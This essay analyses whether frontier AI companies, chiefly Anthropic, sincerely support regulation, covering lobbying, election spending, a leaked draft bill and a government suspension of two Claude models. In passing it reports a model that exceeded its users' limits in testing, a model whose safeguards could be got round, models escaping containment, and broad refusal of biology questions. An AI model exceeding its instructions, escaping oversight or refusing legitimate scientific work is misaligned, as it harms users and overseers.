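| EU AI Act | Lobbied in 2022 for fewer duties; signed the code of practice in 2025 | Signed the code | Lobbied to move duties to its customers; signed the code with reservations | Refused to sign the code |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Opposed it | Asked for a weaker bill, then leaned in favour | Opposed it | Opposed it |
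| SB 53 (California) | Asked the state to accept federal or European compliance instead | Endorsed it | No endorsement; trade groups opposed it | Called it a positive step once it had passed |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Welcomed it once the governor had signed | Doubted an early version, later supported it | No endorsement; trade groups opposed it | No endorsement; trade groups opposed it |
| Ten-year ban on state AI laws (2025) | Asked for relief from state laws | Lobbied against the ban | Lobbied for the ban | Lobbied for the ban |
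| Political money, 2025–26 | Its president and his wife gave about $50 million | Gave $20 million to a group that wants stricter rules | Not among the largest named donors to the main anti-regulation group | Put in $65 million, then took back $25 million |

The code of practice in the first row is a voluntary text that helps developers show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI's earlier record in Europe is the clearest example of a company publicly asking for regulation while privately lobbying for less of it. In 2023, while Altman was calling for global rules, TIME published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022 (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023). In the paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. That is a reasonable view of a general-purpose model, but it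 would also have spared OpenAI many duties.

The companies split most sharply over the ban on state AI laws, which the House passed in May 2025. The Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft pressed the Senate to keep it. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied members of Congress to vote against the ban, which angered White House officials. Amodei called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in a newspaper article quoted in Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

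Anthropic's support for state laws also doesn't fit the prediction that companies would use regulation to keep competitors out. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic praised the exemptions for start-ups, which it said "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens". In June 2025, Anthropic's Jack Clark complained that an early version of the RAISE Act might hurt smaller companies. The bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, replied that it wasn't aimed at them.

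But Anthropic has also asked for weaker rules. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to reduce the state's power under SB 1047 to punish a developer before any harm had occurred. The legislators accepted several of its changes, and Amodei then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

The same differences continued in 2026. In June, OpenAI published a framework for federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises the framework for specifying preemption in much more detail than the thresholds, measurement methods or institutions that would assess models. When the Massachusetts Senate passed an AI safety bill, Anthropic supported it, while OpenAI objected and recommended something closer to the Illinois law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts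 AI Safety Bill*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed that the industry regulate itself through a body like FINRA. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) notes that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the idea.

None of the four companies is known to have asked lawmakers to extend any of the five proposals to smaller developers. Altman came closer in 2023, when he called for licensing without naming a threshold. But the public record is incomplete, because companies choose which letters to publish and often leave opposition to their trade associations. Supporting a law can also be a way to avoid a tougher one, and SB 53 mostly required what Anthropic already did, so Anthropic's endorsement of it is weak evidence about the company's intentions.

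### Money in the midterm elections

Two rival networks of political groups spent heavily on AI policy in the 2026 elections. Public First, which wants stricter rules and whose funders include Amodei and Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The other network, Leading the Future, spent at least $54 million.

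*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $50 million in political donations, mainly to Republican campaigns. Only part of that went to the Leading the Future network, for which *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) relays a figure of $25 million. In September Brockman backed out of giving another $25 million, according to *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* (Daily Caller News Foundation). A refund that thezvi mentions reduced Meta's spending to $40 million.

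Anthropic and the president of another leading AI company paid for opposing campaigns. This is evidence against the leading companies working together to close the market, since they would then be expected to fund the same side. It doesn't rule out a scheme by Anthropic alone, because a company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would also fund candidates who favour strict rules.

The results also show that the spending had limited effect. Bores lost the New York primary even though Public First spent $15 million to support him and Leading the Future spent only $8 million to defeat him. Voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future and ten of the 17 backed by Public First, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats, which makes its success rate less impressive. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI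 groups changed their tactics when they met a backlash from voters of both parties.

### Two studies of industry influence

Researchers who have studied the industry's influence more broadly mostly worry about corrosive capture. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts on American AI policy what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts were mainly concerned that companies would secure no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasised some goals. Experts mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9.

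These numbers count what experts brought up, so they don't measure how often each method works. Seventeen people are also too few to represent the field, and they spoke before any of the three state laws on frontier developers existed. The interviews are more useful as a list of things to look for, such as agenda-setting, which leaves little trace in a voting record or a letter about a bill.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) tried to count such methods. They used earlier research and media reports to list 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories, then searched 100 news articles by hand and found 249 instances. The most frequent categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and "elusion of law", which includes violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The arguments that most often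 accompanied these mechanisms were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake.

Companies that wanted to shut out competitors would be more likely to stress that AI is dangerous. The arguments in the articles are those of an industry that wants to be left alone. But the count has serious limits as evidence of what companies do. Several articles can describe one event, and journalists prefer to write about conflict and wrongdoing. The researchers also use a wide definition that includes breaking copyright law, which doesn't necessarily involve influencing a regulator. Most of the 249 instances would fall short of Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof. Neither study tested whether a rule limited to frontier developers would keep competitors out.

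### The leaked draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft of a federal AI law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page document, last edited on 29 September, with an empty findings section and some penalties left blank. The draft never names Anthropic, but Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, confirmed that it came from the company.

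Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department the main regulator. Covered developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers and let outside evaluators assess them every 180 days. The evaluators would have to register with the department and tell it within 72 hours of finding an imminent danger. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

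The table compares the draft with the FRONTIER Act, its main competitor, and with Anthropic's other proposals.

| | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (September) | Amodei's outline (November) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compute threshold | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations | No figure |
| Who can stop a model | The government | The regulator, in an emergency | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The regulator |
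| Outside evaluators | Rated and assigned | Licensed | Register and certify themselves | Licensed, or government staff |
| Stricter state laws | Survive unless federal law is at least as strong | Overridden on some subjects; since 19 November, would survive | Overridden on some subjects | Survive in most areas |

The September draft partly fits both predictions. Its threshold is a tenth of that in the FRONTIER Act or the state laws, so it covers more challengers. But Rijo reports that it also has a $500 million revenue test and two tiers of duties. Sacks had feared that a start-up adapting an open-weight model would become subject to all the rules. The revenue test makes that very unlikely, although the draft counts later fine-tuning along with the original training when measuring a model. The draft should also make clearer whether such a start-up counts as a developer. The provisions that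 weaken regulation are easier to find.

Anthropic's draft would stop states from making their own rules on safety disclosure, outside evaluation or incident reporting, although they would keep their laws on child safety and civil rights. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the FRONTIER Act then contained similar preemption. Anthropic's draft went further by also stopping state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Eight states suing OpenAI have asked for roughly this kind of order, which would halt its tests of advanced models until it has adequate safeguards.

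In June Anthropic had opposed preemption unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own framework, according to Quartz (2026). The draft did not meet that condition in several places. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that the June framework included penalties linked to a company's worldwide revenue and a government power to block dangerous models. The draft kept a blocking power but made it hard to use.

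To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The judge would give no special weight to the opinions of the department or the evaluators, and could suspend the model for 45 days at first.

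The judge would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the text doesn't require the judge to consider the harm of not suspending the model. Suppose a 45-day suspension stopped all of Northgate's sales and cost it $2.5 billion, and the model had a 1% chance of causing a $300 billion disaster in that time. The suspension would prevent $3 billion in harm on average, more than it cost. Calvin's objection is a little overstated, because the judge would reach this step only after finding that a catastrophe was imminent. The bigger obstacle is the word "imminent", since a judge might decide that a 1% chance doesn't qualify.

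Safety advocates criticized the draft, though some were angrier than others. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, according to thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He still thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, mainly because the regulator could write hardly any new rules. He also predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audits. Calvin wrote that he became "viscerally angry" while reading the draft, and that passing it would leave people less protected than they are now. Bores asked how Anthropic could still think its June proposals were sufficient after the attack on Hugging Face. Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment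 and on AI systems that do AI research.

Cimino replied to four criticisms in a statement that thezvi reproduces. He promised to rewrite the preemption clause, which he called "not precise enough", so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut a model down. He defended the use of a court by comparing it to emergency orders in workplace safety, and added that officials could abuse a power to stop models. He wrote that the damage thresholds came from existing California law and might need to be reconsidered. He also pointed out that the draft let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally and required reports when a model broke out of containment and got into outside systems.

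That last provision seems to answer one complaint by thezvi, who thought that an attack like the one on Hugging Face would not have to be reported because it did less than $1 billion in damage. His reply to the comparison with workplace safety is stronger. A court in a workplace safety case can grant a temporary order before hearing the employer, and he argues that a dangerous AI model calls for at least the same speed.

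The draft shows that Sacks was partly right to accuse Anthropic of saying one thing in public and lobbying for another. But he thought its lobbyists wanted more regulation than Amodei admitted, while the safety advocates found that the lobbyists had asked for less.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Several critics thought Anthropic had written the draft out of fear of the Trump administration, and it had reason for that fear. On 12 June 2026, within days of Anthropic's proposal that governments should be able to block dangerous models, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two of Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Lawfare, the department ordered it "to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably sort its customers by nationality,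 so within hours it shut off both models for everyone.

The government ordered export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that people could get round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes this as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Anthropic called the order disproportionate. Just Security reports that the company considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, and that the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. On 26 June the government allowed a limited set of approved users to access Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

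An executive order of 2 June had said that it was not intended to create mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress argues that the suspension and the administration's other steps still amounted to a licensing system. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually wants less regulation, worried that developers would have to guess what officials might do next. According to Mayer Brown (2026), on the day the department partly relented, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models to a small group first.

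The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models with the White House before the order. If a competitor's complaint had caused the suspension, regulatory power would have served one company against another. But S&P Global reports that an official responsible for export controls told Congress the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", and neither confirmed nor denied that Jassy had complained. Amazon's interest is also unclear, since it develops its own models but owns a stake in Anthropic.

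The suspension makes it harder to believe that Anthropic can expect a government veto to be used only against others. The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* interprets it the opposite way, arguing that the chaos made the whole industry want the predictable approval process Anthropic had been seeking. That may be true, but if a suspension of Anthropic's own models counts as evidence of a scheme, it's hard to think of an event that would count as evidence against one.

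Fear of another suspension could explain why the September draft required a court's approval. Bullock similarly wrote that somebody who took safety seriously might still limit powers that a hostile president could abuse. That fear explains less of the preemption, because the states had not suspended anything. It's also unclear whether the draft would have prevented what happened in June. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model, but Cimino wrote that it left export controls in place.

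### Arguments and the people who make them

Hot Air begins its attack on Amodei's November essay by saying that to understand what people do, "you first have to understand where their interests lie". Knowing a company's interests helps predict what it will ask for, but it is a poor way to judge whether the company is right, because people with something to gain can make correct arguments.

A speaker's motive matters when listeners can't check the claim themselves. Anyone can read SB 53 and see that its main duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, so Amodei's motive for saying so is irrelevant. Outsiders have to trust Anthropic about when it originally meant to start its delayed training run. Other researchers can examine the reasoning behind Amodei's forecast that AI agents could take over the internet, but part of his evidence may come from unreleased models, and his company profits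 if people think its products are powerful.

The same standard applies to the critics. Sacks's investments are a reason to ask for evidence when he predicts that safety rules would make the United States lose to China. They don't make him wrong about the threshold of 10^25 operations, which is printed in the draft.

### How much does a call for regulation reveal?

Suppose an observer wants to know whether Northgate is sincere, meaning that it would support a useful safety rule even if it expected to lose money by it. The observer starts out undecided, at 50%. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief, says that the odds should change according to how much more likely the evidence would be from a sincere company than from an insincere one:

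odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if sincere ÷ chance of the evidence if insincere)

The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The last column treats each piece of evidence as the only one.

| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if insincere | Belief that Northgate is sincere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It calls for regulation | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| It never calls for regulation | 10% | 30% | 25% |
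| It delays a training run, with no commercial reason | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| It delays a training run that it had a commercial reason to delay | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| It privately circulates a bill weaker than its public position | 20% | 50% | 29% |

A call for regulation is only weak evidence that a company is sincere, because an insincere company also has many reasons to make one. It may want to look responsible, influence a law it can't prevent, or burden a rival. The delay is much stronger evidence, provided that an insincere company would rarely do the same. If there is a good commercial reason for the delay, it is hardly better evidence than the call.

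If Northgate called for regulation, delayed a run and circulated the weaker bill, the observer could multiply the ratios for the three actions, assuming that they are independent once the motive is known. The observer's confidence that Northgate is sincere would then be 67% if the delay had no commercial reason and 41% if it had one. People can therefore agree on everything Anthropic has done and still differ on its sincerity, because they disagree about what the delay cost. They may also start with different levels of confidence. Somebody who starts at 20% should rise to 24% after only a call for regulation, but to 50% after only a delay with no commercial reason.

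### What the costly acts cost

Anthropic may have had several commercial reasons for postponing pretraining by at least six weeks. It could use the chips to serve customers in the meantime. The delay was partly meant to protect the new model's weights better, which also protects the company's trade secrets. A promise of safer models may appeal to businesses and investors. Amodei denied that a security incident had forced the delay, but outsiders have only his word for that. The postponement therefore belongs closer to the fourth row of the table than to the third.

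OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra is no better as evidence of motive. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model did not reliably stay within its users' limits in internal tests. A company that cared only about profit would also hesitate to sell businesses a model that exceeds its instructions, since it could expect complaints and lawsuits.

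This autumn, Amodei answered a list of Calvin's complaints by listing decisions that he says were costly to Anthropic (thezvi reproduces his list). Besides the delayed release of Mythos, he cites Anthropic's decision to block so many biology questions that scientists joke about it and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. The blocking is better evidence about motive than the training delay, because customers can see the refusals and choose another supplier. The filters probably also reduce the risk of a ruinous lawsuit, but competitors face that risk too and have accepted more of it, if Amodei describes them correctly.

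His list also includes the confrontation with the Defense Department. The administration banned Anthropic from Pentagon contracts in February, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. The conflict was clearly expensive, but it shows a willingness to defy the government more than a wish for rules on frontier models. A gift that thezvi mentions, of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund, would be worth about $75 billion at the flotation's valuation. It suggests generosity but doesn't show what Anthropic wants from Congress.

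Calvin's list had included deals for $500 billion of computing, the growing use of Claude to develop its successors, and a new version of Anthropic's safety policy that dropped its commitment to stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary flexibility and called the computing deals ordinary business. The policy change matters for the calculation because a company gives up little by making a promise it can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive. The same is true of Anthropic's voluntary 14-day waiting period.

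Anthropic also lost out from the suspension of Fable 5, but it didn't choose the suspension, so the loss isn't evidence of the company's sincerity either way. Its later conduct is more informative. Anthropic kept asking for the government to have the power to stop models, first a narrow power in September and then a much broader one in November.

The timing makes the November request less persuasive as evidence of motive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress on 3 November, 259 to 173 in the House at the latest count and 56 to 44 in the Senate. On 19 November Representative Trahan announced that the FRONTIER Act would no longer override stricter state laws. Congress therefore already seemed likely to move in that direction when Amodei asked for much the same on 30 November, and a company that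 merely wanted to stay influential might have made the same request.

Anthropic took a greater risk in May 2025, when it lobbied against the ban on state laws. The administration wanted the ban and most of the industry supported it, and a company as small as Anthropic, valued at $60 billion, could not expect to gain much by offending both. This is the strongest evidence of sincerity in its lobbying record, though the September draft would have given up part of what Anthropic had fought for. The promised replacement will be worth comparing with the November outline, especially on who may stop a model and which state laws remain in force.
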